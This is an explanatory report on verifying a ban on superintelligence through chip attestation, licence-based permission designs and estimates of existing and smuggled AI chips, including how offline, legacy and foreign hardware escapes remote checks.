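# Offline, older and self-built computers that a ban on superintelligence could not check remotely

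## What is attestation, and which computers cannot provide it?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Some researchers think that building it with anything like present methods could cause human extinction, and they want governments to ban it until it can be built safely. Most proposals for checking compliance with a ban would check specialised chips, because the most capable AI models are developed using large numbers of them.

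Attestation is a signed report from a chip, checked remotely by someone else, that identifies the device and the software it is running. A government could make it compulsory through a firmware mandate, which is a legal duty to build or install attestation or usage limits in a chip's lowest-level software, its firmware. Inspectors could then supervise a compliant data centre with far fewer visits. But plenty of hardware cannot attest, or cannot do so in a way that a suspicious foreign government would believe, and a ban has to cover that hardware by other means.

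### Why bans count computation

It is hard to ban dangerous capabilities directly, because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and after training the dangerous step may already be over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for a halt. Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred to limit capability, but settled for limiting computation as the available proxy.

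Compute is a workable proxy partly because large training runs are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Governments can also use export controls to keep advanced chips from a buyer, and the operations in a training run can be counted. Algorithms and datasets are much harder to find or withhold. The European Union's AI Act already uses a count of operations, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25. However, regulators rely on the developer's own figure and, as Ansari points out, have no independent technical means of checking it.

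The unit in these rules is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training repeats an astronomical number of times. A FLOP total describes a whole training run, however many chips share the work and however long they take. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity, in FLOP per second, and because chips differ widely, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip (a processor designed for training and running AI models in data centres). The MIRI draft fixes it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. FLOP and H100-equivalents relate roughly as distance relates to speed:

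total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually used × seconds

Proposals disagree about where the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, compares eight of them. Only four set a figure above which training is illegal, and those figures vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A lower limit takes less hardware to break, so the choice of figure largely determines which forgotten or hidden machines matter.

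### How attestation works

Attestation is already an ordinary commercial technology. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Google uses a version to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use one to prevent cheating. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues pieced together how attestation works on the H100 from patents, the open part of Nvidia's driver code and their own experiments in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

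A private key produces digital signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 during manufacture, where only a security processor on the chip can read it, and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. This requires permanent storage that the owner cannot read or rewrite, and a factory that writes the key into it. Attestation works only if the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner who extracts the key can make other chips appear to be the registered one.

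**Measurement at start-up.** When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program in read-only memory. That program computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before starting it. The fingerprint is a short number (a cryptographic hash) that changes if anyone alters the software. That software then does the same for the piece after it, and so on. The hardware must prevent anyone from changing the first program after manufacture, because an owner who could replace it could have it record the fingerprint of approved firmware while loading something else.

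The verifier (whoever is checking the chip) sends it a challenge, an unpredictable number that the chip must include in its reply. Without this precaution, an owner could save one accurate report and resend it every month for years. Birkholz and colleagues describe two substitutes for the challenge, a trustworthy clock inside the device and a number that a third party broadcasts at intervals. All three methods require a communications path, because the report still has to leave the machine. The challenge shows only that the chip signed the report recently, and the measurements in the report may date from the last time the machine started up.

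**The signed reply.** The chip combines the measurements with the challenge and signs the result. On the H100, the report holds 64 measurement records, and the chip signs it with a key that it derives at start-up and certifies with its permanent key. The hardware has to keep the signing circuitry separate from the software being checked, because otherwise that software could forge the report.

The verifier traces the signature through a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root so that a doctored driver cannot substitute another. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Finally, it compares each measurement with a list of approved reference values and fails the device if any measurement doesn't match. The verifier must trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine devices and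 to publish honest reference values, and no circuit in the chip can provide that trust.

Attestation verifies an H100's identity, firmware and security settings, but it does not show whether the chip is training a forbidden model. Inspectors enforcing a ban would also want something like a tamper-proof count of operations, which Ansari rates as still needing research. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had the feature.

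Nvidia also built its system to let customers who rent a chip check the cloud company hosting it. The design does not try to resist someone who opens the chip package and probes the inside, because hardly anyone would do that in a commercial cloud. Under a ban, the suspect is the chip's owner, perhaps a state with a good laboratory and years to work on it. CNAS cautions that commercial mechanisms typically lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) goes further and judges the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Attestation from a modern chip is therefore weaker evidence than the cryptography alone would suggest.

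### What an update can and cannot add

A firmware mandate could not bring an existing device into compliance through a software update if its chip left the factory without a secret key, and better programming would not change this. The owner controls the machine that receives the update. If the update contains a key, the owner can copy it to other machines or to a program that imitates a compliant chip. If the chip generates its own key instead, the manufacturer would have to certify a public key received over the network, with no way to tell whether it came from a real chip or an imitation. An update also cannot supply the unchangeable first program, because the owner can overwrite anything it writes to ordinary memory.

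The H100 is in a better position because it already has the key and the read-only code, and new firmware could put them to new uses. But Scher and colleagues observe that chip owners could choose not to update, and a law against refusing only helps if the authorities know who has the chip. An expiring licence, a signed permission that a chip must keep renewing to work, would deter owners from refusing, but only if their chips were already built to stop without one.

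Scher and Thiergart discuss mounting a secure device beside an AI chip after the chip is made. They suggest the device would take one to two years to develop and about another year to mass-produce and fit. Someone would first have to find each chip, however, and they consider that less reliable than equipping new chips at the factory. Baker and colleagues note that fixing a flaw in the silicon itself could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

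### Two proposals

The MIRI draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety requires, potentially decades. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. It also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025 that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

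The draft also sets a registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the largest group of chips that anyone may hold without declaring it. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025. Larger groups must be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips count as one group if they share a location, have fast links between them or work together on a job, so owners cannot avoid the limit by spreading them around a building. The draft relies on physical access because Scher and colleagues think current chips are not secure enough for any other method short of destroying them. They would welcome attestation as a later replacement.

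The figure of 16 comes from calculating what a small site could do if its owner ignored the rules. A small site is a group of chips in one place that stays below the registration limit. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers at about 1,978 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Chips sit idle for part of a real training run, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. That brings each chip back to 989 trillion operations per second.

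- 16 chips × 9.89×10^14 = 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58×10^16 = about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years

An undeclared site can therefore reach the monitored range in a week. The drafters accept this because models of that size have so far looked harmless. They regard two years for one prohibited run as somewhat impractical, which seems fair for a site working alone. The rule on existing models is more worrying, because 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, and somebody who wanted to make an openly available model more dangerous might well wait that long. Other proposals set limits as high as 10^27 FLOP, which the same 16 chips would need 2,000 years to reach.

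Plan A is a proposal to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines how the plan works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies continue to train models there, under a cap on capability that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the cap at about the level of the most gifted humans, and AI systems at that level spend the following years working out how to make smarter ones safe.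 The plan has a time limit partly because an estimated 1.5 percent of existing chips are never found, and a cheating government could use them in secret.

### The hardware that falls outside

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever there is enough capacity to violate an agreement, it must be under control. But their analysis covers only AI chips in the narrow sense, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They note that legacy and general-purpose chips lack built-in security. The table sorts the hardware that remote checks would miss by the step at which attestation fails. The groups overlap, so an old graphics card in a disconnected computer belongs to two of them.

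| Group | What it includes | Which step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Air-gapped machines, which have no network connection to the outside world | The fresh challenge and the signed reply. The chip may have a perfectly good key, but no message gets in or out. |
| Legacy | Devices already sold when a mandate takes effect that lack the required mechanism | Usually the secret key, which no update can add. Where a key exists, the owner can decline the new firmware. |
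| Reprogrammable | FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase | The start-up measurement. A fingerprint of the owner's own circuit design matches no approved value and does not reveal what the circuit computes. |
| Home-made | Chips from small laboratories | The secret key. Nobody has to build one in, and no trusted manufacturer certifies it. |
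| Foreign-made | Chips from countries outside the agreement | The verifier's check. The reports may be in perfect order, but they rest on the word of a manufacturer that the verifier has no reason to trust. |

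## Does taking a machine offline put it beyond control?

Disconnecting a machine from the network prevents remote attestation, but whether it also puts the machine beyond control depends on the chip's design. In a report-only design, the chip reports on itself when queried and otherwise runs normally, so an air-gapped machine can keep computing without reporting anything. In a permission design, the chip slows down or stops unless it holds a valid, expiring licence, so going offline doesn't help the owner.

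### Report-only designs

A verifier who sends a challenge to an air-gapped machine gets nothing back. The machine might be switched off, broken or training a forbidden model, and the verifier cannot tell which. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related limit for connected machines, where trusted hardware can produce evidence of what a chip did but cannot stop the owner from running other software that produces no evidence.

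A law can still impose consequences when a machine stops reporting. The nearest real example is the Chip Security Act, an American bill aimed at smuggling. Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it to the House in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism showing whether anyone had illegally diverted them. If the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in permitted hands, the government could require a report after a reasonable time for repairs. The text does not direct officials to require a kill switch, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who cosponsored the act, had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting, which would have been a permission design.

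The toughest option in the Chip Security Act has each chip signal its location over a network. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia representatives told him they could implement the bill's measures, which their own trade association had called potentially infeasible. An air-gapped chip cannot send such a signal, so the bill also accepts periodic on-site audits, which its supporters' campaign page, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, presents as protection for air-gapped data centres. For offline machines, the rule would therefore depend on visits instead of remote reports.

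A machine that stops reporting is a useful warning sign only if this rarely happens. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading AI developers are trying to improve security through measures such as air-gapping, which isolates machines from outside networks. If legitimate owners keep thousands of machines permanently offline, a cheat's offline machine will not stand out.

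### How a licence reaches an offline chip

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal permission design that needs only new firmware. On an air-gapped machine, it would work roughly as follows.

1. **Request.** The owner collects the ID number of each chip and sends the list to a regulator from another computer, by email or through a web portal. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
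2. **Signature.** If the regulator approves, it signs a small file for each chip with its private key. The file contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles per second would use them up in just under six days.
3. **Delivery.** Somebody carries the file to the machine, for instance on a memory stick. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
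4. **Metering.** The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works.
5. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until somebody brings one.

The chip's ID never changes, so in the basic version nothing new has to leave the machine after the first request. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for chips that renew their licences through human intermediaries. A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

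A cycle counter measures only how much a chip is used, so an owner could save up licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes requiring a signed report that the chip has used its old licences before granting more, though at an air-gapped site somebody would have to carry that report out. A clock would give each licence an expiry date, but it would have to keep time when the power is off, and the owner must not be able to set it back. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an outline of a more secure chip, calls for a real-time clock protected by tamper detection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) develop that design further in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposing chips that would stop working unless the owner installed a signed update at set intervals, such as every three months. They think this should be feasible in an air-gapped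 environment.

### How long should a licence last?

A basic licence limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes, so its holder can train whatever they like until the licence runs out. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a three-month licence would allow more than seven such runs. For an offline site of that size, the regulator would have to issue very short licences or send inspectors to see what the machines were doing.

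Existing chips may not be able to record enough used licences for each licence to be short. The most secure place to record them is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years, which is already too long for the 1,000-chip site. Petrie also describes a version without this limit, in which the chip generates a fresh random request and waits for the regulator to sign it. Somebody at an air-gapped site would then have to carry messages in both directions at every restart.

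### Which chips could have it, and what would it cost?

Petrie's design requires a chip that rejects firmware that is unsigned or older than the installed version, and that has some memory the owner cannot alter. Nvidia's public documentation implies the H100 qualifies, although it does not reveal how much protected memory is free. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, found many of the necessary features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. It proposes applying licences mainly to AI chips in data centres, with limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards only if those cards later come under export controls.

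Hospitals, laboratories and armed forces have good reasons to keep some machines offline, such as protecting patient records or military secrets. Licensing could make these machines less reliable, even if each needed only a small file every few months. In Petrie's design, a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, so a power cut could leave a hospital's scan-reading computer idle until someone fetched a new file. The hospital could keep spare licences on the machine, but a cheat would also want to hoard spares.

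Armed forces have a more basic objection to giving an international body the power to switch their computers off, and they may not want to tell it how many chips they have or where. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that concentrates this power. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from a minimum number of authorised parties, which protects against one hostile government but not a hostile majority. A suspicious state would also want to check that the chip contains no hidden functions. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with relying on such chips.

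Small users could have a less burdensome option. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip could always fall back on a permanently approved set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips may work together. A hospital's server could then keep working even if it missed every renewal. This seems like a good trade-off because a small machine on its own poses little threat.

### Can existing machines be retrofitted?

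Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for the firmware would take about three months and a sturdier version six. In the best case, the firmware could reach new and previously sold chips within a year, and a more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. In 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

Ansari's figure of 18 months to four years for development comes from CNAS work by Aarne and colleagues. In their notes to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues take a range of two to five years from the same work, for a setting in which capable states might try to break the mechanism but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure options might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the estimate came out, so they counted the two to five years from their own time of writing, which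 puts the ideal version between late 2027 and late 2030.

They are more optimistic about retrofitting and think it could take one to two years if the authorities are already tracking the chips, which is doubtful for offline machines. Regulators cannot push an update across an air gap, so somebody has to bring the firmware to the machine, install it and raise the chip's minimum permitted version to stop the owner from restoring the old one.

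Software-based attestation appears to make up for the missing secret key. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it on the Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. The verifier sends the chip a challenge and starts a timer. The chip then runs a program that computes a checksum (a short number summarising data) of the program's own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the challenge. The program is nearly as fast as it can be made and occupies all of the chip's processors. If an attacker has altered it, the answer will be wrong or noticeably late.

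This works on a chip with no built-in key, but only under assumptions that a ban could not make. The verifier must sit in the same computer as the chip, where messages take around 500 billionths of a second, because ordinary network delays would hide the timing differences. SAGE puts the verifier in a protected area of an Intel processor, which an outside party has to attest in the usual way. The verifier must also know the chip's exact model, number of cores and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, because they are defending against remote attackers who can change only software.

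An unwilling owner, by contrast, can change the hardware or refuse to run the test, and Ivanov and colleagues exclude attacks that block it. If the owner is absent, nobody is there to start the program or pass on the result. An inspector beside the machine with a trusted verifier might be able to meet the technique's assumptions, so it could be more useful during inspections than as a substitute for them.

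Newer work has not removed this obstacle. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) also looks for software methods that need no factory-installed secrets. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies individual graphics processors by small differences in their timing, without special hardware or a manufacturer's key, and is meant to work even on recent consumer cards. It also checks a machine's claimed location by measuring how long messages take to travel to known points on the internet. These methods would be valuable for legacy hardware that is online, but an air-gapped machine cannot take part in the location test or send back its timings.

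### Tampering

A permission design gives the owner a strong motive to attack the chip. Physical tampering has already defeated some commercial attestation systems, and licences depend on similar protections. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of defence. Tamper-proof hardware would withstand every relevant attacker, whereas tamper-resistant hardware would stop only those who can't afford to break it. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has tampered with it.

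CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and Ansari also favours it over absolute tamper-proofing as the standard for treaties. Tamper evidence works best against a state that fears exposure and is much less help against one that no longer cares about being caught. If the machine is offline, inspectors won't see the evidence until their next visit. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the chip and a separate security processor in an enclosure that would disable the chip when it detected an intrusion, without waiting for an inspection. The enclosure would also have to let out a great deal of heat, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

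Petrie argues that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. This helps the regulator, because someone who defeats the protection on one chip gains only that chip's computation.

### How much can an isolated machine do?

An air gap also limits the owner to their own hardware, because joining a larger training run would require exchanging updates with other sites, which in practice means going online. Using the same assumptions as the MIRI draft, the table shows how long an isolated site would take to reach the lowest and highest of the training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

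| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 years | 32,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

A single offline workstation is therefore almost irrelevant to training a large new model, even if its owner ignores every rule. A whole cluster at one site is the serious case, because its chips can have fast links to each other without any outside connection, so isolation barely hinders it. If the chips need licences, the owner must keep obtaining new licences or tamper with a large share of the cluster. If they are older chips with no permission mechanism, nothing in the hardware will stop them from running, and enforcement depends on finding the building, chiefly through inspections and its power use.

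## How many AI chips already exist, and how many would go missing?

Anyone searching for hidden chips first needs to know how many chips exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Roughly 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

The stock is much larger now. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. If that pace held through 2026, the total is now around 50 million. This is a projection, but recent sales make it believable. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom, which supplies Google's custom chips (TPUs), shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is about half the TPU capacity Google held at the end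 of 2025. The computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. In a separate count by location, based on customs records and domestic production, about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

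### How outsiders count chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish the number of chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates it from the company's accounts. Epoch splits the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter among chip models, using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For the generation that includes the H100, this gives about $126 billion of revenue outside China, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million for $100 billion, which is closer to the lower count but implies a price of $25,000 per chip.

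Epoch estimates the number of Google's TPUs by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by a chip price calculated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Indirect estimates like this can be far off. Epoch first estimated, largely from evidence about data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its main AI chip. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference is about 730,000 H100-equivalents.

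Figures for China's own chips are less reliable. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, would produce about 805,000 chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China, but a fourfold disagreement would still make it hard for inspectors to know how many chips to look for.

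Most individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database have a 90 percent interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the same margin applied to the whole stock, the range at the end of 2025 would be 13 million to 30 million H100-equivalents. The uncertainty in the total is probably smaller, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel and Nvidia, the largest seller, is the best documented.

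Converting chips to H100-equivalents adds some imprecision. Epoch compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, whereas the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers. The two measures usually give similar ratios between chips, but a chip's real performance can differ from its specification.

Epoch AI's database covers the main AI chips of the largest designers and leaves out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. It counts chips when they are delivered and never subtracts those that owners retire. It has no full breakdown of who owns the chips outside the big companies it tracks, and those chips would be the hardest to find under a ban.

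### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling offers the best evidence of how many AI chips can go missing when people have a reason to move them. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of China's computing power. The world total already includes these chips, because somebody bought them legally first.

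Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips on sale inside China.

The first method of estimating diversion starts from a database of public allegations, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The largest is an American indictment alleging that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. The second largest concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites.

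Those two cases make up almost 90 percent of the total, and neither is settled. The Supermicro indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth of servers reached China, so Epoch uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for that case. Epoch also allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It applies a further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20 percent.

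Epoch then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of the total, so each chip counted in the database stands for four. The main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for this detection rate, which means each known chip could stand for anywhere from ten to 1.25, though a note gives 10 to 60 percent. Epoch bases the rate partly on detection of tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), which are loose analogies for the most important number in the calculation. It also argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. The method yields a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

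**Resale.** The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It generally assumes that each dealer sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, but it allows up to 40,000 for the months of the H20 ban because the *Financial Times* had reported on one dealer who sold almost $400 million of chips in that time. Epoch then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

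The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on diversion. It is somewhat reassuring that they roughly agree, but they share several cases, and much of the evidence for both comes from journalists.

There are two other public estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended their figure to 2025. Epoch modelled its own resale method on Grunewald and Fist's. The table gives the medians as Epoch reports them.

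| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 chips, or 103,000 H100-equivalents | 169,000 chips, or 159,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 chips, or 312,000 H100-equivalents | 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents |
| Total | ChinaTalk: 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100-equivalents | 466,000 chips, or 663,000 H100-equivalents |

The gap is wider in computing power than in chips because Epoch thinks smugglers carried newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H100's, and the *Financial Times* had described a Blackwell chip as the most sought after on the black market. All the intervals are wide, with CNAS's for 2024 running from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

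Later evidence also points to a large trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips through six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

### A smuggled chip is not always a hidden one

Under a ban, the Chinese government would be responsible for finding the chips smuggled into China, and it may already know about many of them. Smugglers hide the chips from the American government, but selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise openly and buyers have little reason to hide a purchase from their own authorities.

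Trade records suggest that chips have been smuggled to China through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference consists of smuggled chips, they went through Chinese customs, so the Chinese government has records of the shipments.

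The 660,000 figure is therefore better for estimating how many chips China could leave off a declaration without the United States being able to name the buyers. It is a poor estimate of how many would be missing if both governments searched honestly. A ban might also make buyers more secretive. A Chinese company that now runs smuggled chips openly would have a reason to move them if it expected the state to confiscate them.

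### Could the authorities find 98.5 percent?

Plan A assumes that the American and Chinese governments find all but 1.5 percent of existing chips. That would leave 300,000 missing out of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

Concentrated ownership makes it more plausible that the authorities could account for nearly all AI chips. The five largest owners held about 14 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and their records should show where nearly all of those are. If the authorities accounted for all 14 million, they could miss 5 percent of the remaining 6 million and still reach 98.5 percent overall. They would also have better information than Epoch does, since Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and to whom.

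But shipping records go out of date when chips change hands. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed, it found only 63 percent of the processors the company had imported. There were grounds to suspect Megaspeed, so most owners would surely account for a larger share, but an average of 95 percent would be hard to reach across thousands of smaller owners in many countries.

If chips start running three months after they are sold, as Epoch assumes, about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. That is 13 times the loss estimated in Plan A. Chips in a warehouse or on a lorry use no electricity and do not appear in any data centre's inventory, so the first weeks of a ban would be a good time to steal them. Public negotiations between governments would also give owners months of warning.

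Smuggled chips alone could use up the 1.5 percent allowance for missing chips. If Epoch's median estimate is right and every other chip in the world were accounted for, China would have to declare more than half of its smuggled chips to stay within the allowance. At the top of Epoch's range, it would have to declare about four-fifths.

A government could cheat without smugglers, though. The United States could hide 300,000 chips by helping its five largest companies hide 2 percent of what they own. These chips would be more dangerous than the same number lost by careless owners, because a government could put them all in one building.

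It would also be hard to tell whether the search had succeeded. Subtracting the chips found from the chips ever made would not settle it, because the missing share is smaller than the likely error in the total. Epoch's mistake about Amazon's chips was more than twice the 300,000. Manufacturers' internal records would greatly reduce the error for Nvidia, but probably less for Huawei, because an American inspector would have no strong reason to believe its records.

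A figure of 98.5 percent seems achievable if both governments want to find the chips and start before owners have had time to move them, but it looks optimistic if one of the governments is cheating.

### What could the missing chips compute?

Even a small missing share is a huge amount of hardware relative to the proposed training limits. Suppose the world has 22 million H100-equivalents, a total it probably passed in early 2026, and 1.5 percent of them go missing. A covert project might use 40 percent of each chip's 16-bit speed.

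- 22 million × 0.015 = 330,000 H100-equivalents
- 330,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 = 1.3×10^20 FLOP per second
- 1.3×10^20 × 31.6 million seconds = about 4×10^27 FLOP in a year

This is about 4,000 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. If the missing chips worked together in one place, they would reach that limit in just over two hours, and 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, in about three months. Under MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, they would reach both limits 2.5 times faster.

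The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of missing hardware.

| What is missing | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 3.7×10^27 | 3,700 |
| 1.5 percent of a projected 50 million today | 750,000 | 9.4×10^27 | 9,400 |
| Smuggled chips, low estimate | 290,000 | 3.6×10^27 | 3,600 |
| Smuggled chips, median | 660,000 | 8.2×10^27 | 8,200 |
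| Smuggled chips, high estimate | 1,600,000 | 2.0×10^28 | 20,000 |

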